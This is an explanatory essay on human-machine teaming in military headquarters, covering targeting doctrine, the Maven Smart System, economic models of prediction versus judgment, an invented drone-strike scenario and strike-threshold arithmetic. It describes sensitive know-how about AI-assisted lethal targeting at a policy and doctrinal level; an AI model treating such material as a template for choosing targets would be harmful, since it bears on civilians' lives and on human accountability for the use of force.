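# Human-machine teaming in the military: how judgment is shared between people and AI

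## What is human-machine teaming in a military organisation?

In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems do interdependent parts of one task and adjust to each other's output. Armed forces use the term both for staff officers who work with software that sorts intelligence, ranks targets or drafts plans, and for crews who work with drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Both kinds of teaming change command and control, which is the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and systems through which commanders exercise it. Military organisations had elaborate ways of dividing up decisions long before they had AI, and the software has to fit into them.

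### How a headquarters turns information into orders

A headquarters works for a commander, who is responsible for the mission, decides what the force should achieve and which risks it may take, and gives the orders. The staff do most of the work that leads up to an order. In a US joint headquarters they are divided into numbered sections, including J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations and J5 for plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect these three sections to help plan "fires", the military term for attacks with weapons such as missiles, shells and bombs. The staff gather reports, work out what they mean and propose several plans, called courses of action. The commander picks one, changes it or asks the staff to reconsider. Orders then go out to the force, reports on their effect come back, and the process repeats.

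John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, reduced this to a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting, the hard step, means fitting new reports to what one already knows and believes, so two officers with the same reports can reach different conclusions. Every action changes the situation, and a side that completes the loop faster can act on circumstances its opponent has not yet grasped. This is an advantage only if the faster side has oriented correctly. Much of the military appeal of AI is that it could provide this speed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a single flight by a Reaper drone already produced between 20 and 40 laptops' worth of data, far more than a staff could read, and software that filters and combines such data would speed up the whole loop.

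For attacks, the loop takes a more bureaucratic form called the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target through checking, approval and attack to assessing the result. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff teach it, the cycle starts with the desired end state and the commander's objectives, followed by developing and ranking targets, then analysing which weapons or other means would suit them. In US Department of Defense doctrine (2018), the next phases are the commander's decision and assignment of forces, then mission planning and execution. The sixth and last phase is assessment.

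An earlier edition from the US Department of Defense distinguishes planned targets from targets of opportunity, which appear during operations. Staff can spend weeks planning for a target such as a bridge. They use a shorter process, called dynamic targeting, for a vehicle that may drive off in ten minutes. Its steps are find, fix, track, target and engage.

No commander can take all these decisions personally. Western forces therefore practise mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates choose how to do it. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a balance between the independence subordinates need to act quickly and the controls that limit risk and keep the force working towards one end. In targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want senior commanders to give guidance and their subordinates to propose targets.

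### People, software and vehicles

The UK Ministry of Defence defines human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems", with the aim of using the strengths of each to outperform an opponent. Its main example is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and stronger machines because they had a better process for working with their computers. Human partners can now add very little to chess engines, so the example is better evidence for the value of good procedure than for a lasting human advantage. The ministry's practical warning has held up better than its chess example. It warns that a force that automates whatever it can and leaves people to do the rest will probably get something cheap and brittle.

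American usage started out narrower. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) divides teaming into humans, machines, their interactions and the interfaces they use to interact. The report found that most people still pictured somebody directing a group of robots, and it urged the Pentagon to widen its definitions to cover programs with no physical form. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such a program an AI decision-support system, or "AI-DSS". This is software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations, which that person may accept or reject. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is in every US combatant command. Newer tools go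 further towards proposing action, such as the one Tucker (2026) describes in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

Teaming with uncrewed vehicles raises its own problems, mostly about the operator's attention. In the "loyal wingman" concept, a pilot directs a handful of fairly cheap drones that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. In Ukraine, by contrast, it still takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. British trials in 2016 looked at operators handling four or five systems at once, which the UK Ministry of Defence considers workable as long as none of them needs concentrated attention. An operator can handle 80 or more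 in a swarm that appears as a single object. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

This section focuses on decision-support software because it influences what a force attacks and why, while the vehicle mostly carries out that choice. The boundary between them is not firm. CSIS argues that the lethal decision is increasingly made in the software that assigns targets to drones, and that governments should regulate this software as a weapon. Current American rules do not go that far. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapon systems and defines an autonomous one as a system that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more input from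 its operator. A program that proposes targets for an officer to approve does not meet this definition, however heavily the officer relies on it.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and review it every year. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill goes further and would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". Diplomats have even less guidance, because international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

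"Team" may not be the right word. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that almost every advanced system requires some teaming, because people need training and a sense of the system's limits before they can use it well. Wood sees AI as different because it adapts, and so will never be wholly predictable. Wood wants soldiers to see themselves as something like dog handlers, who know the animal and answer for what it does. The comparison is helpful but limited, because an AI system, unlike a dog, can partly belong to a software company that can retrain it overnight.

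### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

How much an officer can still change depends on when the officer can intervene. *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024), by a retired US Air Force general, gives the two usual terms. People are "in the loop" if they must approve each action before it happens, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself and they can only stop it. In a further arrangement, someone sets the area, period, kinds of target and permitted weapons beforehand, and the system then acts within those limits without anyone reviewing each case. Warships' close-in guns come close to this when the crew switch them to automatic against incoming missiles.

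As software proposes more actions, a person's role tends to shift from approving each one to vetoing some of them. Suppose an officer needs thirty seconds to check a proposal properly and the software produces six a minute. The officer can check two, and the other four must wait, go to somebody else or be approved after a glance. A commander who will not accept the delay has a strong reason to let actions proceed unless someone objects. According to The Washington Times (2024), Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a symposium that it no longer seemed possible to keep a person in the loop for every decision an autonomous system makes.

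Doctrine has moved the same way. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new text describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a human supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that officers keep control of every engagement. The two accounts are compatible, since a program may start searching for targets, compiling the target file and matching weapons to targets while a person still takes the last step.

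One headquarters can use all of these arrangements at once. Hinote offers a tentative division of labour in which people decide whether to use lethal force and under what rules, machines identify targets and match weapons to them subject to a human veto, and the two share the choice of tactics. Hinote expects some of these guesses to prove wrong. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) places decisions on a sliding scale from human-only to machine-only, depending on time, risk, law, trust and the available data.

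The wording of official policy also leaves open who must approve what. American policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and British policy to "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

### A possible missile launcher, from sensor to order

In an invented case, an army corps faces an opponent who hides missile launchers among farm buildings. The commander has put launchers at the top of the target list, ahead of artillery and supply dumps. This ranking is a judgment, which means deciding how much each outcome matters and which risks are worth taking. An intelligence officer then sends the corps's one spare drone up the eastern valley, which leaves the western valley unwatched.

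At 05:40 a drone films a long vehicle under netting beside a barn. An image-recognition program gives it a score of 0.83 for "launcher". The score is a prediction, which means it fills in missing information from available data. Deciding which scores deserve attention is a judgment, and two people made it eight months ago, when a software engineer and an intelligence major agreed that the screen should show everything above 0.80. Had they chosen 0.85, nobody in the headquarters would have seen the barn. They set one threshold for all images by weighing missed launchers against wasted analyst hours. The contractors who labelled the training pictures also influenced the score. If they saw few combine harvesters, the program has had little chance to learn what a harvester looks like under a net.

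That was the find step. To fix the target, a second program links the vehicle to a radio signal intercepted nearby during the night and raises the score to 0.91. An analyst now has to make a positive identification. Italy's note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places this identification at the same point in dynamic targeting. The analyst has forty other alerts waiting and sees the red box and the score before looking properly at the picture. The analyst may therefore be subject to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The analyst confirms that the vehicle is a launcher.

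Tracking the launcher means keeping the drone overhead, but an infantry company has asked for the same drone. A captain on the operations desk turns the company down. By refusing, the captain accepts more risk to some soldiers across the valley in order to track the launcher, though nobody would call this a targeting decision.

Next a program checks the position against the no-strike list and finds that the farm is not on it. People compile that list partly from law and partly from policy, so a clear result reflects their earlier choices about what to protect. Another program estimates that a strike would kill one civilian, but it uses population figures from a winter survey. It is now harvest time, and labourers may be asleep in the barn. A third program ranks the available weapons. It puts rockets, which would take four minutes, above an aircraft with a smaller bomb, which would take twenty-five,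 because the developers gave speed the most weight. The screen doesn't offer the option of waiting for the vehicle to drive clear of the barn, because nobody built it in. The UK Ministry of Defence has warned about this sort of situation, saying that filtering by AI could leave an operator just one rational choice and produce "the illusion of a human made decision".

The corps commander is asleep. Under mission command, a colonel on the night shift may approve strikes on launchers when the estimate is below two civilian deaths, a limit the commander set last week. The estimate based on the winter survey is one, so the survey has also determined that the colonel decides. The colonel asks the legal adviser, who works from the same estimate, whether the expected harm is proportionate to the military gain, and then approves the rocket strike.

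The order goes to a battery 40 kilometres away, whose crew see coordinates but no picture. The drone operator is the only person in the chain watching the barn door, and can call off the strike until the crew fire. Nobody comes out, and the battery fires. A program then compares images from before and after the strike and marks the vehicle as destroyed. An analyst files the clip as a confirmed launcher, based on the identification made at the fix step, and the software company adds it to the training images for its next version.

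## Where does human judgment go when machines make prediction cheap?

In the farm example, software made the predictions and people supplied the values. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay base their theory of military AI on this division. They expect armed forces that adopt machine prediction to need more human judgment, and from more people.

### Prediction and its complements

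*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) splits a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. It matches these, in order, to the four steps of Boyd's loop: observe, orient, decide and act. The match is not exact, because the beliefs about an enemy used in orienting are seldom free of values, and values are part of judgment.

*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an article in The National Interest, uses the everyday example of an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying one.

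The economic part of the argument is about complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. When predictions get easier to make, an organisation makes more of them, and each one needs good data and somebody to decide what to do about the result. Goldfarb and Lindsay see the same pattern in older military technology. Engines and long-range guns took over much of the acting, and digital sensors and networks took over much of the observing. Guided weapons then allowed smaller forces to replace massed fire. But a force that drops one bomb where it used to drop a hundred must know exactly where to put it, so headquarters grew and their staff needed more education. AI is now taking over part of the orienting, and they expect human effort to shift again, this time towards judgment.

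The argument depends on each prediction needing a fresh judgment, and many do not. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, which a developer can write into the software, leaving the doctor little to decide. Other conditions, such as diabetes, depression and hypertension, vary so much between patients that a doctor has to weigh each case. If people can specify the judgment in advance, one decision covers thousands of cases and machines can do the rest; otherwise somebody must judge every time. In *From prediction to transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) expect decision rights to move to wherever judgment is still needed, which in an army could be up or down the chain of command. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore ask of any AI system "who makes the motivating judgments and when".

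The little evidence there is comes from civilian work. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) cites a study of a call centre in which AI suggestions raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices, while the most experienced agents gained very little. The software predicted what a good agent would say, so being able to predict it unaided was no longer much of an advantage. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) discusses an experiment at a university debating competition. An AI tool made the weaker debaters clearer, while the stronger ones improved in refutation, rhetoric and credibility, which the paper tentatively attributes to better judgment. Both findings fit the theory, but neither setting involved an enemy or put lives at risk.

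### Where machines have the advantage

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI's usefulness to vary with the data available for a task and the difficulty of the judgment, and they combine these two factors in a table.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting error |
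| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming. Example: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage. Example: strategy and command |

Ordering spare parts belongs with logistics and administration. An army that has replaced the same gearbox thousands of times has good records of when gearboxes fail, and nobody disputes the aim of keeping vehicles running. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can probably help with anything bureaucracies already do well. But the advantage depends on someone setting the right task. In their National Interest article, they point out that no just-in-time supply system could have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance in Ukraine.

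Targeting errors can happen when the goal is clear but the data is poor. A weapon programmed to hit missile launchers has a clear goal, but if its developers had few pictures of this enemy's launchers, it may hit a fuel tanker or a friendly lorry. Clear goals make such tasks tempting to automate. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan from the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software. He objected that the programmers would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Soldiers normally get round such problems by repairing software in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships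 by helicopter, and in Vietnam debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

Intelligence work often has the opposite problem, with plenty of data but difficult judgments about what matters. A staff may hold months of drone footage and phone records from one town, and software can find twelve men who keep visiting the same house. They could be fighters, cousins, or people buying petrol, and whether the visits matter depends on the mission. If the force has stopped fighting insurgents and started protecting an election, much of the old data is no longer relevant. Goldfarb and Lindsay label only this part of the table human-machine teaming, and they warn that people must put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the software.

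Goldfarb and Lindsay think people keep the advantage in strategy and command. Decisions such as whether to accept a ceasefire have too few comparable cases to learn from. In 2022, even with the best data available, almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that the main questions in that war were what its leaders wanted and how much they would risk, and that these were hardly questions of prediction.

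The table is useful for sorting tasks, but it comes from reasoning, and nobody has measured where real military tasks fall. "Defined" means only that somebody has written the judgment down, and that judgment may be bad. Tasks can also change category, as the hunt for launchers did when the harvest began and data were no longer plentiful. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) bases much of its case on the view that war seldom offers the quality data and clear judgment that AI needs. Lindsay's 2023 article explains that commerce does offer them because companies have orderly records, endless repetitions and courts to enforce the rules, while wars are rare and confused. That contrast is fair for the first weeks of a war, but after three years of filming the same enemy's vehicles, an army may have better data on them than many companies have on their customers.

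### How sure is sure enough to fire?

A small calculation shows how much can depend on judgment when the prediction stays the same. Let B be the gain from a correct strike, C the cost of a wrong one, and p the probability that the target is what the software takes it for. On average a strike is then worth pB − (1 − p)C. If holding fire is worth zero, striking is the better choice when

p > C / (B + C).

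This is a military version of a condition in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018). The paper's model compares a risky action with a safe one.

A commander who thinks a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good (C = 9B) should strike when p, the probability that the strike is correct, is above 0.90. A commander who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad needs p above 0.99. Suppose the same software, using the same pictures, gives both commanders 1,000 candidates, each with p = 0.95. The first commander strikes all of them and should expect about 50 errors, while the second strikes none.

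Each of them would also think the other badly wrong. If C = 9B, the 1,000 strikes bring 950B in gains and 450B in losses from the 50 errors, a net benefit of 500B. If C = 99B, they bring a net loss of 4,000B. Better image recognition would settle this disagreement only if it raised p above 0.99.

Suppose instead that the software is overconfident and the true probability is 0.80. The screen still shows 0.95, so the commander with the 0.90 threshold still strikes all 1,000, now with about 200 errors. The expected benefit of 500B becomes an expected loss of 1,000B by that commander's own values. The more cautious commander avoids this loss because 0.95 is below that commander's threshold.

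In practice, hardly anyone writes down a value for C. The 0.80 in the farm example was only a threshold for alerts. If a tired night shift starts treating every alert as a target, 0.80 becomes the threshold for firing. Firing at that threshold assumes that a wrong strike is only four times as bad as a correct one is good, a ratio nobody in the corps ever discussed.

Checking p is a separate job that requires evidence from outside the software, such as a report from soldiers who reach the wreck. A score of 0.95 is a true probability only if about 95 in every 100 objects with that score turn out to be launchers. The headquarters in the farm example had no such evidence, so its records would make the software look accurate whatever had been under the netting. The check must also be recent, because a test in April is weak evidence of accuracy in August, when the fields fill with combine harvesters.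 The figure of 50 errors is only an average, and if most of the mistakes have one cause, they may all occur in the same valley in the same week.

The formula also assumes that holding fire is worth nothing, which is rarely true. If waiting has a value S, the threshold becomes (C + S)/(B + C). If C is again 9B, and keeping a drone overhead until the vehicle leaves the barn is worth half as much as a correct strike, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If the launcher is about to fire and waiting would do as much harm as a correct strike does good, the threshold falls to 0.80. Nobody in the farm example chose a value for S, because the developers had not included waiting as an option on the screen.

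Prediction alone does not make a strike lawful. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, and lawyers have no common unit for the two. *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* examines whether using software to help weigh them changes how commanders reason about proportionality.

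### Spotting the hidden cost

The 2018 model from Agrawal and colleagues separates two skills that both count as judgment. One is noticing a hidden opportunity that makes the risky action better than it looked, and the other is noticing a hidden cost, such as labourers asleep in a targeted barn. The claim that judgment becomes more valuable is therefore too broad.

In the model, a decision-maker who knows nothing about the target holds fire, so only a hidden opportunity can change the decision. A decision-maker with a good prediction is already inclined to strike, so only a hidden drawback can change it. If e is the chance that the machine reveals the true state of affairs, the value of spotting hidden drawbacks is proportional to e, and the value of spotting hidden opportunities is proportional to 1 − e. If better software raises e from 0.2 to 0.8, the skill of finding reasons to stop becomes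 four times as valuable, and the skill of finding reasons to go ahead loses three-quarters of its value. An army that applied this result would promote people who are good at finding reasons to stop. The result depends on the starting point, however. A force that already strikes on suspicion would use better predictions to fire less, and might value different people.

The model gives less reason to expect that officers will use the skill. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person who watches fewer kinds of case judges each of them better. The person therefore does best to concentrate on the cases where judgment matters most and follow the machine's output in the rest, including some where the person would have decided better. The person keeps formal authority over those cases, but the machine has what the economists call "real authority". An analyst with forty alerts might study the ten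 nearest to villages and accept the machine's output on the others. If high-stakes cases become more common, the analyst does best to narrow the focus further, leaving a wider range of cases to the machine.

How developers build the software can make this worse. Agrawal and colleagues find that when a hidden downside is at least as large as the difference in value between a correct and a wrong strike, better human judgment favours software that makes more predictions and gets more of them wrong. This makes sense because an alert person can catch the errors. But that person has limited attention, and a developer who relies on the analyst to catch errors will send them more doubtful cases.

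The abstract of *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a related paper by the same economists, describes prediction and judgment as complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this idea to war because judgment there is so difficult. Their conclusion may still be right, but the economic support for it is weakest when judgment is hardest, which is the case they care about most.

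### Distributed agency

The strike formula requires an officer who has some idea of B and C before the score appears. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the officer's part can be separated so cleanly from the machine's. Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, wrote this policy brief for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. She calls agency, the capacity to make choices and act, "distributed" because it arises from the relations between people and systems, so nobody can work out what an officer is able to choose by studying the officer alone.

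Search software lets an analyst look for patterns in a million phone records, which no analyst could do unaided. But the results leave out most of the context, so the analyst may lose another way of understanding the town where the calls were made. For example, a sudden burst of calls to plan a wedding may look like preparation for an attack.

Bode mainly criticises the practice of listing what people and machines each do best, then assigning tasks accordingly. Engineers have done this since at least the 1970s, and Bode finds the same approach in the UK Ministry of Defence's concept note. But these strengths are not fixed. A person who is good at interpreting images while searching for targets may be poor at it while watching a machine search, because people are bad at staying vigilant when little happens. Bode prefers to place each working arrangement on a spectrum from more human agency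 to more machine agency, then ask how much the balance matters for the task. More machine agency may be acceptable in processing data but much less so in nominating targets.

The two accounts differ over the role of the colonel on the night shift. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, the colonel received predictions and supplied a judgment, perhaps a poor one because the data were old. For Bode, the choice between rockets now and an aircraft later had largely taken shape before the colonel saw it. If prediction and judgment are separable, the army should clean up its data and train its colonels, but if they are not, it also has to change what the screen shows, because even a well-trained colonel will still choose between the two options on it.

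An experiment could help decide between the economists' view and Bode's. Researchers could show officers the same facts and probabilities on differently designed screens, and record the probability at which they are willing to fire. If that threshold stays the same, the officers' values exist independently of the software and the economists' division works well enough. If it moves when the box round the vehicle turns from grey to red, Bode is closer to the truth. Bode's account needs something like this, because Bode urges armed forces to map their practices along the spectrum but offers no unit for measuring them. Counting how often officers overrule the software would not be enough, since an officer may agree with it for good reasons.

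American military writers have been moving toward Bode's view. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI redistributes thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, and that armed forces should evaluate how well the whole arrangement fits its surroundings. The U.S. Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* makes a similar case about the Army's NGC2 command system, in which machines sort data, connect signals and generate possible explanations while people concentrate on meaning and risk. This resembles Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour, except that the machines also do some of the interpreting when they propose explanations. An officer who has to choose between "launcher", "decoy" and "fuel truck" is less likely to consider that the object might be a harvester.

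The idea also applies to people who never enter a headquarters. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, by Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, traces concerns about human agency across a system's whole life. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that agency remains an under-recognised part of human judgment and control. The two accounts agree on this point more than their different terms suggest, because asking who made the motivating judgments, and when, also leads back to the engineer and the major.

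### When the machine has a view of its own

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about programs that recognised images, translated text and planned routes. According to Georgia Tech's summary, their 2022 article treats judgment as the point "where humans must intervene". Language models in 2026 draft whole plans, compare them and recommend one, and it is hard to recommend a plan without valuing some outcomes over others.

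Suppose a model ranks two plans for taking a town. Plan A needs two days and will probably cause 60 casualties. Plan B needs five days and will probably cause 20. If the plans are otherwise equal and the model ranks plan A first, the ranking implies that saving three days is worth at least 40 more casualties. The staff may see only a remark that plan A "maintains tempo". The strike formula similarly implies a limit on C. Advice to fire at p = 0.95 makes sense only if C is below 19B, whether or not anyone has given the model a value for C.

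These weights come from several sources. A model first learns from a vast body of text that includes many opinions about war. Developers then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, so raters who prefer decisive plans can make the model more decisive. The company may also give it written principles, and the armed force adds its own instructions. The weights can therefore emerge without any single person deciding how much three days should count.

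*Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) defends the original distinction between prediction and judgment. It is largely right about the mechanism, since a language model produces text by predicting what comes next. But a prediction of what an experienced planner would recommend can substitute for that planner's judgment. The three economists anticipated this in 2018, noting that whenever a person overrules the machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and after enough interventions the machine can infer when such costs arise. They also admitted that they had defined judgment as whatever nobody can describe well enough to put into code. Under that definition, a skill stops counting as judgment once a machine acquires it, so the claim that judgment stays with people cannot be wrong.

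There is a strong case that armed forces are automating judgment as well as prediction. Every ranking a model produces includes value choices, models can learn from officers' corrections, and busy officers have good reasons to accept the result. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgment "deeper into the system". Brenner (2026), however, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI will improve strategic planning but that leaders cannot rely on it for judgment. Many of Brenner's reasons concern data that are missing, corrupted, secret or faked by an opponent, but a human strategist with the same files has these problems too.

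One reply is that automated judgment is rigid. Developers have to settle an automated system's judgment before the task begins, while a person can adapt, a difference Agrawal and colleagues call the "flexibility gap". In their model, a small gap can have a large effect. Suppose a planner reviewing a draft has a 0.8 chance of noticing an improvement on each pass, and stops when a pass turns up nothing. The planner finds four improvements on average. An automated system that is 10 per cent worse at noticing them has a 0.72 chance on each pass and finds about 2.6 on average, over a third fewer. Better tools also make human judgment more productive in this model, so the economists suggest that progress in AI could make full automation less attractive.

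But the model assumes that the machine's judgment is no better than the person's, which is the point in dispute. If a language model were 10 per cent better at noticing flaws, its chance of noticing one would be 0.88, and it would find more than seven improvements to the planner's four. The flexibility gap, a good argument against the software of 2018, is also much weaker now, because a language model doesn't apply one fixed rule about when to revise a plan. It responds to the situation, even though its training is over.

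The 2018 paper offers two better reasons why machines may be slow to learn military judgment, though neither rules it out. Machines need many examples to learn from, and some decisions are too rare to provide them. They also need people to train them, and staff who expect the software to replace them have an incentive to sabotage the training.

The best reply is that no amount of data can establish how much risk a state ought to impose on its own soldiers to spare foreign civilians, however capable models become. That is a choice, and it binds people who did not make it. A model may still suggest a sensible value for C, perhaps a more consistent one than a tired colonel would. In the National Interest article, Goldfarb and Lindsay insist that only humans can answer questions about values, goals and priorities. Models can now produce answers to such questions, but the claim holds up well if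 it is about who has the standing to decide. If a model's value for C guides a strike, somebody has adopted that value by buying the model, writing its instructions or approving its plan without asking what value it used.

The theory's question of who judged, and when, still applies to a language model as much as to an alert threshold. But its forecast that more AI will mean more human judgment does not follow, because a headquarters can accept the values that come with the software.

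A staff could find out how a model weighs mistaken strikes against correct ones by giving it the same case many times, raising the probability that the target is valid from 0.80 to 0.99, and noting where its advice changes from holding fire to striking. If holding fire has a value of zero, a change at 0.90 implies C = 9B, where C is the harm from a mistaken strike and B is the benefit of a correct one. If the change comes at 0.85 when the report mentions a "launcher" and at 0.97 when it mentions a "suspected launcher", the model has no stable value for C, and the wording of the report is affecting its advice. The commander would then need their own value for C to compare with the model's, and few commanders have ever had to write one down.

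## What does AI do in a military headquarters, and does it improve decisions?

The US military's Maven Smart System combines on one screen most of the jobs that separate programs did in the farm example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, soon replaced it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the system works from Palantir documents, public demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

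### From sensor feed to strike order

Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. A targeting team may need drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports, and many sensors produce data in formats that other systems can't easily read. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

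Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. People could not review this many images by hand. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Analysts check the models' labels, so they have a fair chance of catching a tractor labelled as a tank. They are much less likely to catch a tank that the software has missed, because without a box they have little reason to look there.

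The next step is fusion, or combining reports from different sensors into one picture. Before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts made at terminals in different places. Now they have a single map, which also shows friendly forces and the civilian population. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models working on the combined data can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. These tasks go well beyond identifying objects. A column of lorries heading north could be a supply run or the start of an attack, and a model's summary may favour one reading before the analyst has formed a view.

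Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, which all concern the attacker. If the estimate of civilian harm comes later, from another program or a lawyer, the user will already have seen one option ranked first.

In the last step, approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result through the sensors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for CSET, examines a version in which the software sends the request up the chain of command, passes an approved target to a firing unit and returns the case to analysts, who assess the damage. In the manual process this replaced, each handover took time, and someone could miscopy a coordinate. The handovers also gave several people a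 reason to re-examine the case, so a headquarters that removes the handovers needs to put that check somewhere else.

### The people behind the screen

Many people influence each step before an officer sees the result.

| Step | People who shape it |
|---|---|
| Data in | Officers who decide where to send drones; satellite companies; officials who grant access to each feed |
| Detection | Computer-vision companies and the NGA, which has produced models for Maven; testers; analysts who check the labels |
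| Fusion | Palantir's engineers, who design the map; the supplier of the language model |
| Ranking targets | Commanders who set priorities; staff who enter them; the supplier of any model that compares plans |
| Weapon pairing | Developers who choose the criteria; units that report their fuel and ammunition |
| Approval | Commanders and legal advisers; developers who decide what the request contains |

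Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had developed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, an American force that deploys at short notice. The corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, recruited the companies and later dropped some of them. Sometimes several companies competed on the same task. Another firm, MORSE Corporation, ran the continuous testing.

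The companies rewrote the software in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system, noted what annoyed them, and joined them on deployments abroad. Soldiers once noticed that a detection algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. This is human-machine teaming in the full sense because both the people and the software adjusted, though the adjustments required an engineer and took some weeks. *Beyond Targeting*, CSET's later set of case studies, also recommends passing operational experience back to software engineers.

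General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, also shaped the system by judging the project on how efficient targeting became instead of on whether the software met development milestones. This gave the team freedom to change direction, and Probasco counts it among the reasons for success. It also made efficient targeting the goal for 21 companies. If Kurilla had asked for fewer mistaken identifications at the same speed, the developers would probably have built a somewhat different Maven.

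### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that the corps used Maven to match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

The claim is impressive, but very little public evidence supports it. Probasco does not say which measure the corps matched, such as the number of targets per day, the time per target or the share of strikes that hit the right target. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, where the enemy hid and civilians were nearby, while the corps was firing at practice targets.

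The two headcounts may also cover different things. The 2003 figure seems to include staff who supported the cell, but the corps figure is for the cell itself, and Probasco does not say whether it includes the company engineers in the room. More companies were working on the software than there were people in the cell. If a hundred engineers, image labellers and testers now do in advance what clerks and analysts once did during operations, the army has saved a lot of labour, but less than a hundredfold.

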